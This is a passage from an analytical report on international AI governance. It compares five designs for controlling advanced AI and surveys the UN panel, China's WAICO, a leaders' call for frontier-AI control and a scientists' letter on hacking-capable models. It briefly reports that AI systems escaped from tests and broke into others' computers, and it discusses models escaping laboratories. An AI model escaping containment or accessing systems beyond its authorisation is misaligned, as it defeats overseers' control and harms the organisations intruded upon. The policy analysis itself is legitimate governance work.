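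Trager points out that the standards would be easy to check, because anyone can read a country's laws. But a good law is not evidence that companies obey it. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons, and its Biopreparat agency made them anyway. Data from cloud-computing firms would help, but would not cover a project that a government runs on its own computers.

The FATF has also been much tougher on weak countries than on strong ones. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, yet it has never put the country on its grey list. An AI body might be just as reluctant to name the United States or China. Trager responds that their suppliers would have leverage, since the Netherlands could refuse to sell them chip-making machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory. This would be market accountability in Grant and Keohane's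 terms, with governments organising the boycott. A boycott would probably work better against either power's commercial AI than against a secret military project.

| Design | Who would control advanced AI | Who could punish the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | The United States and China, as joint enforcers | Each other |
| Intelsat for AGI | An American-led project | Allies, by blocking major decisions, shutting down data centres or withholding chips |
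| Treaty with national institutes | Companies, under government auditors | Their own governments, and foreign institutes if they had access |
| Open global investment | Companies | Shareholders, courts and the home government |
| Standards body | Companies and national governments | Trading partners |

In all five designs, a great power that broke the rules would have more to fear from other governments or investors than from international officials. The designs differ mainly in what those governments or investors could withhold. The standards body would depend least on the controller's consent, because the Netherlands would not need American votes to stop selling chipmaking machines. But it would do the least to keep a government from misusing AI inside its own borders.

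### Existing bodies and calls for new ones

No existing international body has the powers any of these designs requires. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea. Less than a year later, Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and the parties involved were too varied. Interest revived in 2026, after AI systems escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers.

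In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a yearly dialogue among governments on AI and an independent scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI's capabilities and risks. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel can give all governments the same facts, which would help small countries that have no testing institute, but it cannot inspect companies or give them orders.

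*Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, warns that UN work on cyberattacks set a discouraging precedent. Government experts first met in 2004 and agreed on 11 rules in 2015, but the rules are still voluntary and attacks on essential services continue.

China has created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as independent and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the other founders. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of developing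 countries, and Guterres said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

WAICO's rules give China no special power. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend (Magliveras, 2026). Once all 29 have joined, a meeting of 20 could therefore adopt a decision with 14 votes, even if China opposed it. However, China hosts the organisation and is by far its strongest AI power. WAICO has only a Council and a Secretariat, with no separate inspectorate or court, so it is not equipped to investigate Chinese companies.

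The presidents of Finland and Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Norway, Canada and Australia, the German chancellor and others issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept compulsory tests before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI reached dangerous levels of ability. It does not ask for a pause or propose any penalty.

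enikos.gr's *AI* reported that 22 countries had signed. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), it was 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the president of the European Commission. The United States, China and India were not among them, and nor were Britain, France and Japan. Four of MacAskill's nine proposed founders signed: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. In his project, those four would be just enough to block a major decision.

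Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. Leaving it open may be necessary to interest Trump, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is who could give the new body orders.

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI that is good at hacking. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) describes their open letter. The body would set standards for containing such models and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually publish. Developers would at first keep these models disconnected from outside networks.

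The scientists argued that voluntary promises were not enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a safety accord at the White House, but it had no formal means of enforcement. A public register would be a modest but useful check, because people in other countries would learn about failures that a company or its government might prefer to hide. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days before the letter that European law could already deal with rogue AI. That law can penalise a company that sells its models in Europe, but it offers little protection against a model that escapes from an American laboratory before its release.

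By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the September call. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr to give it some force. They want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU to admit AI companies to their markets only if the companies accept safety tests and independent audits, and to agree on common limits for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Those governments could act without waiting for the United States or China, but they would have to be willing to do without the best models if the companies refused.
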